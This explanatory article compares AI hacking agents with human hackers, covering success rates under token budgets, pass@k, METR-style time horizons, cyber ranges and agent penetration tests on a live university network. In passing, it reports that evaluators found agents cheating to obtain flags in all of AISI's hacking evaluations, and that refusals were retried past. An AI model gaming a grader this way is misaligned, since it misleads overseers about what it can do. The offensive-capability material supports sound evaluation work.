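# Time-based and success-based comparisons of AI agents and human hackers

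## What is being compared when an AI agent is measured against a human hacker?

AI developers, universities and government institutes test how well AI systems can hack, which means finding weaknesses in a computer system and using them to reach something its owner meant to protect. A score alone is hard to interpret for anyone who has not seen the test, so evaluators compare it with what people can do. They mostly do this in one of two ways. The first is to count how many of a fixed set of tasks the AI system solves within a fixed allowance of text, time or money. The second is to estimate how long a task the system can complete with a stated reliability, where a task's length is the time a human expert needs for it. Evaluators call this length the time horizon.

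The human hackers in these comparisons are people who break into systems with permission. Some take part in hacking competitions, others test clients' defences for a living, and many are represented only by a time in minutes.

### The agent and its budget

An AI agent is a language model, a program that reads and produces text, run in a loop with tools that let it act. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 hacking tasks from Stanford University, describes the loop in three steps. The agent writes a response that includes a command. The surrounding software runs the command on a computer and returns the output. The agent adds the output to its memory and responds again, until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. In this version, the memory holds only the opening instructions and the last three exchanges, so the agent soon loses the record of what it tried earlier.

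That choice about memory is part of the scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, was minimal, with a command line, the programming language Python and a way to submit answers. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate one, ARTEMIS, for *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands out work to sub-agents, keeps notes and a task list, and passes each finding to a separate module that tries to reproduce it. Any score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold, though headlines tend to name only the model.

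Models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and a token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Evaluators can also cap the number of steps, the time or the spending. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that such caps keep tests affordable and comparable. The caps vary widely. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons and up to 100 million when it tests an agent on a simulated network. An agent that fails under a small cap may have lacked the skill or run out of tokens, and the score is the same either way.

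### Puzzles, real networks and simulated ones

Most of the tasks are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained security puzzles in which the solver must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a Hong Kong competition, in which the solver is given a login page that requires one-time passwords, along with its source code. The code reveals a username and password, and a programming error lets the solver bypass the one-time passwords. The files contain only a dummy flag and the real one is on the running server, so the solver must break in to score.

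Flags make marking easy because a program can compare the submitted string with the correct one. *Beyond Success Rate* allows three submissions per attempt, runs every task three times and averages the results. Difficulty is harder to measure. AISI sorts its own CTFs into levels named after types of people, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert, which is already a rough comparison with humans.

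Unlike a capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, a penetration test has no flag that marks success. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as security testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks to get round the protections of an application, system or network. It often involves real attacks on real systems. NIST divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and notes that testers may also try to trick staff into revealing their passwords, which a CTF puzzle doesn't involve. Nobody knows beforehand how many weaknesses a live network contains, so results can't be scored as a share of the total or checked against an answer key. Lin and colleagues had to devise a scoring scheme that adds up the technical complexity and severity of each finding. Because a live test can do damage, a researcher watched the agents throughout their test on a university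 network and could stop them.

Cyber ranges fall between puzzles and live networks. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes them as interactive simulations of an organisation's network, systems and tools, where people can train and test products safely and legally. They are useful for evaluating AI because an attack takes many linked steps. AISI's range The Last Ones, for example, simulates a corporate network and requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on why the institute moved beyond adapted public CTFs, criticises those puzzles for lacking realism, having limited complexity and representing defensive monitoring poorly. Ranges have so far only partly fixed the last problem. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, acknowledges that its ranges had no active defenders and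 no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Whose time goes into the comparison

Competition results are the easiest human figures to obtain, because the competitions have already happened. Zhang and colleagues grade the difficulty of their tasks by first solve time, the time the fastest team took in the original contest. It ranges from 2 minutes for the easiest task to 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest. Because these times come from the fastest team, perhaps with several members working at once, there is no reason to expect an ordinary professional to match them.

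Evaluators who want to compare agents with more ordinary professionals have to hire them. METR, the research non-profit that developed the time horizon, pays people with skills in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally work with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Lyptus Research is making a similar effort for hacking, and its advertisement *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* offers to pay professionals to contribute their times on offensive security tasks.

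These timings depend on several judgement calls. The people METR hires start each task without knowing the system, like a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knew it would need less time. METR (2026) adds that top engineers would be faster than its recruits. However, METR also discards failed attempts. If it treated a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours, the measured task lengths would go up.

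The human time in these comparisons is often an estimate, so "a task that takes an expert eight hours" may be one that no expert has finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports timed attempts by experts for just over a third of the tasks behind its time horizons. For the rest, experts estimated how long the work would take, and AISI acknowledges that their estimates may be too high or too low. Its figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones is also an estimate.

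Professional penetration testers, by contrast, are compared with agents working on the same target. Lin and colleagues recruited ten testers, paid each a flat $2,000, and asked for at least ten hours of work on a network of about 8,000 machines. The agents worked from the same kind of virtual computer. The study compares what each side found within a shared time limit, rather than measuring how long a person takes to complete a given task.

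### One agent, ten tasks

An invented example shows how the count and the length can diverge. An evaluator gives an agent ten CTF tasks and one attempt at each, with a budget of 5 million tokens per attempt. Experts have already worked through the same tasks while being timed.

| Expert's time | Agent's elapsed time | Tokens used | Solved by the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 40,000 | Yes |
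| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 90,000 | Yes |
| 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 150,000 | Yes |
| 25 minutes | 6 minutes | 400,000 | Yes |
| 40 minutes | 38 minutes | 5 million (limit) | No |
| 50 minutes | 9 minutes | 1.1 million | Yes |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 41 minutes | 5 million (limit) | No |
| 2 hours | 22 minutes | 2.8 million | Yes |
| 4 hours | 35 minutes | 5 million (limit) | No |
| 8 hours | 44 minutes | 5 million (limit) | No |

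The agent solves six tasks out of ten, so its success rate at this budget is 60%. For the time horizon, the evaluator asks where along the scale of human time the successes give out. The agent solves five of the six tasks that take an expert less than an hour, and one of the four longer ones. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to the ten results passes through a 50% chance of success at a human time of about 70 minutes, and through 80% at about half an hour. The same agent on the same afternoon therefore has a success rate of 60%, a 50% time horizon of 70 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes. (Ten tasks are far too few for anyone to trust the horizons, but the arithmetic is the same with a hundred.)

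If the evaluator added ten more five-minute puzzles and the agent solved them all, its success rate would rise to 80%, although the agent would be no better than before. The time horizon would hardly change, because the agent was already known to solve five-minute puzzles. If the experts were instead replaced by ones who needed half the time on every task, both horizons would halve, but the success rate would stay at 60% because it isn't calculated from human times. A success rate compares the agent with people only when it is set beside human results, for instance those of a human team attempting the same ten tasks.

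### Human time, elapsed time and tokens

In the table, the agent took 22 minutes and used 2.8 million tokens on the task that takes an expert two hours. Only the expert's two hours go into the time horizon, where they measure how difficult the task is, not how fast the agent did it.

An agent with a three-hour time horizon at the 50% level has a predicted even chance of success on tasks that take human experts three hours, provided the tasks resemble those in the test. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works, which might be only twenty minutes. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. In its 2026 note, METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace at the stated success rate. The word "serial" matters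 in hacking because much of the work is repetitive. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Checking a thousand machines for the same flaw would likewise count as a short task, even if it took one person weeks.

Elapsed time, from the start of an attempt to its end, is a poor measure of ability for both AI agents and humans. METR does not publish it for agents because it varies greatly with the company running the model and with the set-up. Several sub-agents can also work at once, so one hour of elapsed time can include more than an hour of machine work. Some of the human testers Lin and colleagues recruited started an automated scan and came back later for the results, so the researchers recorded active time, judged by typing, separately from elapsed time. Elapsed time is still the right measure when speed itself matters, as it does to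 a defender trying to react, and a time horizon cannot replace it.

The number of tokens an agent uses rises with the time a task takes a human. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions, with wide variation around the trend. With a fixed token budget, the agent therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. All four failures in the table ended at the limit, and with ten times the budget the agent might have solved one or two of them, which would have raised both its success rate and its horizon. For this reason, AISI states its budget whenever it states a horizon in full. Tokens also cost money, and the failures account for 20 million of the roughly 24.6 million tokens in the example. Cost per success includes them by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes.

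### Why evaluators want a human yardstick

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Barnes et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon because the real-world meaning of AI test scores remained unclear despite rapid progress. A minister or company director can do little with a score of 60% on a set of puzzles, but can more easily picture work that would take a specialist a full day and compare it with the specialist's salary. AISI tracks how fast AI hacking ability is improving to help governments prepare, and works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which turn the findings into advice for businesses. It prefers human timings, despite their flaws, because it considers them a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. Human timings also put tasks from different sources on one scale, which percentages from different tests cannot do.

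Readers can easily misread a figure in hours because it seems self-explanatory. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes enthusiasts who see METR's chart as a sign that machines will soon match skilled people at most work, and worriers who see it as a sign of catastrophe, though the chart measures neither. The time a task takes people is also an inconsistent guide to how hard it is for AI. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find difficult, so two tasks that each take an expert an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

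## What does a success rate at a fixed budget show?

A success rate needs no human timings, so it avoids the argument over which people's times to use. The evaluator chooses the tasks, sets a cap on each attempt, lets the agent try every task several times and averages the results. The choices made at each step can change the percentage a lot, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone what those choices were.

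### From a set of tasks to a percentage

AISI's tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are fairly typical. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, uses 70 tasks from a suite of 96 so that it can compare new models with old ones. Of the 70, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice with roughly one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A model that succeeds in 210 of its 350 attempts has a success rate of 60%.

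Repeated attempts are necessary because a language model's output is partly random. The same agent may find a puzzle's weak point on one attempt and use up its tokens on a bad idea on the next.

A success rate depends on how evaluators handle refusals and cheating. In AISI's test, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by retrying a few times. If it had counted refusals as failures, the score would have reflected the model's willingness as well as its skill. Cheating can raise the score, because a program that checks flags awards the point however the agent got the flag. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, also from AISI, warns that pass rates don't show how a model reached its result, and that the many pieces of software in an agent test leave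 plenty of room for bugs. To find out how an agent succeeded, evaluators have to read the record of the attempt.

### One attempt or several

An agent has some chance p of solving a given task in a single attempt. The average of p over all the tasks is the single-attempt success rate, which is what most people mean by "success rate". Evaluators also report pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass@k as the main statistic in AISI's tests of models before release, although AISI's 2026 posts on hacking mostly average over attempts instead.

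If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and one attempt's outcome doesn't affect the next, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. It therefore succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 20%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, in five attempts and 89% in ten.

This formula gives too high an answer if you use an agent's average success rate over a whole set of tasks. If an agent solves each of five tasks 60% of the time and can't solve another five at all, its average is 30%.

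| Attempts per task | Formula applied to each task, then averaged | Formula applied to the 30% average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 42% | 51% |
| 5 | 49% | 83% |
| 10 | 50% | 97% |

The agent can never solve more than half of these tasks, yet the shortcut predicts that ten attempts will solve nearly all of them. The shortcut always overestimates the success rate unless every task has the same p. Extra attempts don't help on tasks the agent can't solve and help little on tasks it nearly always solves, and an average doesn't show how many tasks are of either kind.

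*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found the same divergence in real data from small language models attempting 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, so each further attempt removes a fixed share of what remains. Over the whole set, the shortfall from a perfect success rate shrinks much more slowly, following a power law, so each doubling of the attempts removes a fixed share. The paper attributes this to a long tail of problems with tiny single-attempt success rates.

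Evaluators rarely know p and have to estimate it from a handful of attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, calculates pass@k for each task with an estimator that Chen and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of ten attempts at a task. Of the 252 possible groups of five attempts, 196 contain at least one success, so the estimated pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the formula instead gives 67%, and that method underestimates pass@k on average.

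The two statistics can differ widely for the same model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios (64%) at least once, but succeeded in only 28% of attempts. If every scenario received the same number of attempts, the model failed more than half of its attempts at the seven it solved. It also solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single-skill challenges at least once, but its average success rate on the challenges that test evading detection was 56%.

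Which figure is more useful depends on the consequences of a failure. On a puzzle that the evaluator resets each time, a failure uses up only tokens, and someone who needs a single success can keep trying. On a live network, a failed attempt may lock an account or alert the defenders, so the next attempt starts under different conditions and the formula no longer applies. Repetition also helps only when there is a way to confirm a success. A flag confirms it immediately, but a suspected weakness in a real system may take hours to check.

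### Success as a curve over the budget

A success rate also depends on the token budget the evaluator sets. The invented agent with ten tasks solved six of them within 5 million tokens. It would have solved five with a cap of 2 million, four with 1 million, and two with 100,000. The same agent's score therefore ranges from 20% to 60% across these budgets.

McFadyen and colleagues define the success rate at a fixed budget by recording, for each attempt, how many tokens the agent had used when it first solved the task. The attempt counts as zero at every budget below that point and as one at every budget above it. The success rate is the average over all attempts, so it never falls as the budget grows. One set of runs with a large budget also gives the success rate at every smaller budget, provided the agent would have worked in the same way under the smaller one.

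Until late 2025, the shape of this curve hardly mattered for hacking tasks. Many models' success rates levelled off early because the models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly over long stretches, so a larger budget mostly just added cost. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published evidence that this had changed. Each ran part of its private set of hacking tasks on leading models released before and during November 2025, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the agent's loop. Because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, AISI added a tool that condensed the earlier history so the agent could continue, and Irregular did something similar.

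Both older and newer models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones went on improving after the older ones had begun to flatten out. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the budgets typical in the field. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models' ability. (The same runs also gave curves for the cost per success, which falls at first as the budget grows and later rises.)

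AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion per attempt, so steady gains can quickly become unaffordable.

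AISI and Irregular note that they tested only hacking tasks, and that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software engineering. They also say they couldn't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used the extra tokens. Their samples were large enough to show that success rises with the budget but too small to estimate the true rates precisely, so the curves and the points where they flatten could shift with more data.

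McFadyen and colleagues drew on a larger set of results, from 71 CTF tasks with five attempts at each and a cap of 50 million tokens. All ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, were still improving at the cap, by which the paper means that their scores grew by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens between half the cap and the full cap. That threshold is low, since two late successes in a model's 355 attempts are enough to meet it. The difference between generations is more convincing. Newer models tended to gain more from extra tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and gain, where 1 is a perfect match.

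Newer models also need fewer tokens. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, the paper's fitted trend implies that the newest needed about 40% of the output tokens that the oldest did. The same cap therefore affects two generations differently. It leaves the newer model more room on easy tasks, where that model needs fewer tokens, but hides more of its ability on hard ones, where extra tokens would have helped it most. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

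The budget also complicates pass@k, because ten attempts at 5 million tokens each use as much as one attempt at 50 million. A pass@10 score may therefore reflect ten times as many tokens as the single-attempt score it is compared with. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several short ones using the same total number of tokens, on five sets of tasks outside hacking. The set closest to hacking was TerminalBench, which consists of command-line tasks. With a total of 10 million tokens, one long attempt solved 66% of its tasks on average, and ten short ones solved 72%. The short attempts moved ahead only at a total somewhere between 5 million and 10 million tokens, because with less than that each one ran out too early to make progress. The newest models gained least from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt.

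Readers often can't check what budget a success rate was measured at. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources that report scores on the tests in their study, most of which were not hacking tests. Of these sources, 42 omitted the token budget and 34 omitted the number of attempts per task.

### AISI's expert-level results

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The figure averages five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens for the two easiest levels, so the model's scores on those levels and on expert-level tasks were obtained with budgets that differ by a factor of 20.

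AISI gives no margin of error for the 73%, and the margin is probably wide because the 70-task selection contains only eight expert tasks. Suppose an agent attempts each of eight tasks five times. It solves five tasks every time, a sixth three times, a seventh once and the eighth never, so it succeeds in 29 of 40 attempts, or 72.5%. The standard error is 7 percentage points if each attempt counts as a separate piece of evidence, but a fifth success on an easy task is almost no evidence of how the agent would do on a different expert task. Treating the eight tasks as the sample instead gives a standard error of about 15 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from the low 40s to nearly 100%.

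In May 2026, AISI reported stronger results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it solved all six of the tasks that AISI estimates would take an expert more than eight hours, and did so on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under that cap, and the sixth every time without it. These scores can't simply replace the 73%, because they come from a different version of the model and from tasks that AISI chose by length rather than by level. Six tasks is also a very small sample. An agent that could solve only 60% of all such tasks would have about a 5% chance of being able to solve all six.

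Some later reports are more careful about uncertainty. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals. It uses ExploitBench, a test in which the model must develop a complete attack from a known weakness. The Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. AISI's newest result comes from a cyber range rather than a set of puzzles. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run.

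Fixed-budget scores are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much a model can do. In its July comparison, AISI matched GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, with closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro with one released five months earlier. Each open model still matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks. This supports the estimated gap in months, but the percentages at either budget don't measure the most these models could achieve.

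### How the choice of tasks drives the percentage

The same agent can be reported as having very different success rates, depending on the mix of task difficulties. Suppose an agent solves all of AISI's non-expert tasks, 90% of its apprentice tasks, 60% of its practitioner tasks and 20% of its expert tasks. It would score 76% on the 70-task selection, because 43 of those tasks come from the two easiest levels. It would score 68% if the four levels counted equally, and 20% on the expert tasks alone.

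Real results from GPT-5.6 Sol show the same effect. The model solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single-skill challenges at least once, 7 of the 11 long scenarios, and 19 of the 197 challenges (just under 10%) in a newer set, FrontierCyber. FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, and the model isn't told where to look. Scoring 10% there may be more worrying than scoring 100% on the single-skill challenges, because each success is a break-in to a system people use.

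Trends also depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn, while scores on its easy and medium tasks had improved steadily for 18 months. Irregular averages over whichever leading models were available at each date and acknowledges that the scaffolds changed as well, so the rise on hard tasks can't be attributed to any single model. Solutions to public tasks may also appear in a model's training data. Irregular reports that the best score on the Cybench tasks of Zhang and colleagues rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, but some of those results cover only part of the set, and some older ones have been adjusted downwards because of such contamination.

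Removing tasks that have become too easy lowers an agent's score, just as adding five-minute puzzles would raise the invented agent's score. An agent that solves 60 of the 71 tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used, including the 27 that every model could solve, scores 85%. If those 27 are removed, its score falls to 75%.

### What would an equal budget for a person be?

People don't use tokens, so comparing an agent with a human hacker at a fixed token budget requires choosing an equivalent limit for the human. McFadyen and colleagues compare the usual tight token caps to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The comparison is apt, but each of the obvious equivalents favours either the agent or the human.

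Giving an agent and a person the same number of hours favours the agent, because it works faster and its operator can run many copies at once. Slow service from the company running the model can remove this advantage.

Equal spending favours the agent even more, at least on tasks with a flag. An average attempt in AISI's experiment cost about $10 at the 50-million-token limit. The testers Lin and colleagues hired received $2,000 for at least ten hours, so $10 would have bought at least three minutes of their time. The same $2,000 would pay for about 200 attempts by the agent. An agent with only a 2% chance per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200. Whether that agent is better than a person who solves the task once, in an afternoon, depends partly on how "better" is defined.

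Giving both sides the same tools removes one source of difference but is not necessarily fairer. A professional may depend on graphical programs, old notes and colleagues, which are not much use to an agent that works through a command line. Restricting both to a bare command line therefore suits the agent, while giving both a full desktop with a mouse suits the person.

A fixed token cap usually handicaps the agent, because it cuts off the longest tasks first, while a human expert has time to finish them. AISI deliberately keeps its cap at 2.5 million tokens so that results are comparable and scores stay low enough to measure. Those are good reasons when AISI compares one model with another, but not when it compares a model with a person who faced no such limit.

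In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) suggests a way to tell when this matters. If the score barely changes with spending beyond some reasonable amount, the raw score is good enough. If the score keeps rising, the measure has to take spending into account. AISI is developing what it calls minimum informative budgets in a similar way, by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. The same test could apply to people, who also solve more when they have longer. An evaluator could give each side a large enough budget for its score to level off, then report the score with the hours, tokens and money each side used.

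The leading agents' success rate on hacking tasks often keeps rising with the budget, and the evaluator still has to choose a budget at which to report it. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both high and low budgets are informative, because high budgets indicate what a well-funded attacker could do and low ones indicate what someone with little money could do. A comparison with humans also requires choosing a budget, since a lone amateur with a free weekend and a professional team with a month call for different caps on the agent.

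## How is a time horizon calculated from human completion times?

A time horizon, unlike a success rate, is based on how long tasks take humans. METR introduced the method for software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and has revised it several times since. The groups that publish time horizons for hacking have adopted most of this method.

### From timed people to a curve

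METR's original set had 170 tasks. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, at eight hours, was speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips. METR included 66 single-step tasks of 30 seconds or less so that it could measure early models, which could do nothing longer. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR averaged the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length, except for 21 tasks that had no human timings, for which it used researchers' estimates.

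The agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, such as how much faster a program runs, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with an S-shaped logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half. Because the formula uses log2, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by exp(b). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, which makes that factor about 1.8.

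The values of h and b are fitted by maximum likelihood, so they are the ones that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble others in the set, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon h of three hours and a slope b of 0.6. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1, so b(log2 h − log2 t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore three hours divided by 2^2.31 (about 4.96), or about 36 minutes. The same curve also predicts the agent's success rate at any other task length.

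| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92% |
| 36 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 65% |
| 3 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 35% |
| 24 hours | 14% |

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends entirely on the slope. This agent's 80% horizon would be 69 minutes with a slope of 1 and under four minutes with a slope of 0.25. In METR's original results, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

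### From horizons to a doubling time

To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the date its developer announced it, and fits a straight line. If the line rises by s doublings a day, the doubling time is 1/s days. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is nearly 12 doublings in about six years, or about one every six months. The fitted line, which also uses the models in between, gives a doubling time of 207 days. The 80% horizons started much lower but double at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

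The horizons themselves are calculated without using release dates. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that the exponential growth in horizons is therefore an observation, not an assumption of the method.

The estimated doubling time depends on which years and tasks are included in the fit. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a second version of its task set, with 228 tasks. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR had to reuse its old figures for the earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Estimates for the same models also changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably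 come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

A time horizon that doubles every 207 days grows about 3.4-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast that the leading horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had raised that guess to more than 100 hours, because a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours.

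### Error bands from resampling

METR estimates its margins of error with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a different set of tasks. The computer picks task families at random from the original list, allowing repeats, until it has as many as before. It does the same with the tasks inside each family and the attempts at each task. Some tasks now appear more than once and others not at all. The computer then refits the curve, records the new horizon and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the error band.

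For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the band ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The larger task set narrowed the band to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes.

*You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat (Benchmark), METR*, a critical post that still considers the work valuable, objects that such bands fail to separate models whose abilities obviously differ. METR largely agrees, and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. But overlapping bands do not show that two models are equal. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy, every model's horizon rises, so a comparison between two models is somewhat more reliable than either figure alone. For the same reason, the long-run trend is more reliable still, with a band of 166 to 240 days around the 207-day doubling time. The criticism does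 hold over a few months, when only one or two new models arrive.

The bands also leave out uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) adds that uncertainty and finds that the bands widen by 14%. Errors in the same direction would matter more. If METR's timings were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow.

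### Does human time track difficulty for machines?

On METR's own tasks, human completion time predicts AI success fairly well. When METR averaged each task's success rate over all the models it tested, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in those averages.

A single agent's 50% chance of success comes more from uncertainty about which tasks it can do than from luck on each attempt. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours and found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% that the standard curve implies if attempts are independent.

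Nguyen and Fithian also used the agents' results to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and compared that with its human time. Difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Accounting for the flat stretch substantially changed the horizons of several models in the 2-to-15-minute range, in some cases moving them outside METR's error bands. The leading models passed that range long ago, but there could be another flat or steep stretch among longer tasks that nobody has built yet.

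Outside software, the link between how long a task takes humans and how often models succeed at it can be weak. In its study of other fields, METR treats horizons as meaningless on a test if more than half the models have slopes below 0.25. Where the method does work, horizons still vary greatly between fields. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and METR estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR also cites an OpenAI test built from freelance programming jobs, in which a model's success did not correlate with the price of a job, even though price is a plausible proxy for the hours a job takes. METR has no explanation for this.

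*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* also objects that METR's tasks cover only technical and reasoning work, so the trend on those tasks does not imply that AI will soon automate most of the economy. METR agrees that its tasks are limited in this way and expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Even within software, the time horizon depends on whose completion times the evaluator uses. On a small set of real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. The agents did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times.

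### One slope for every agent

Agents sometimes fail very short tasks that should be trivial. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures make it fit the data much worse. Fitting therefore produces a flatter curve, which tends to lower the 80% horizon and, for a strong model, raise the 50% horizon.

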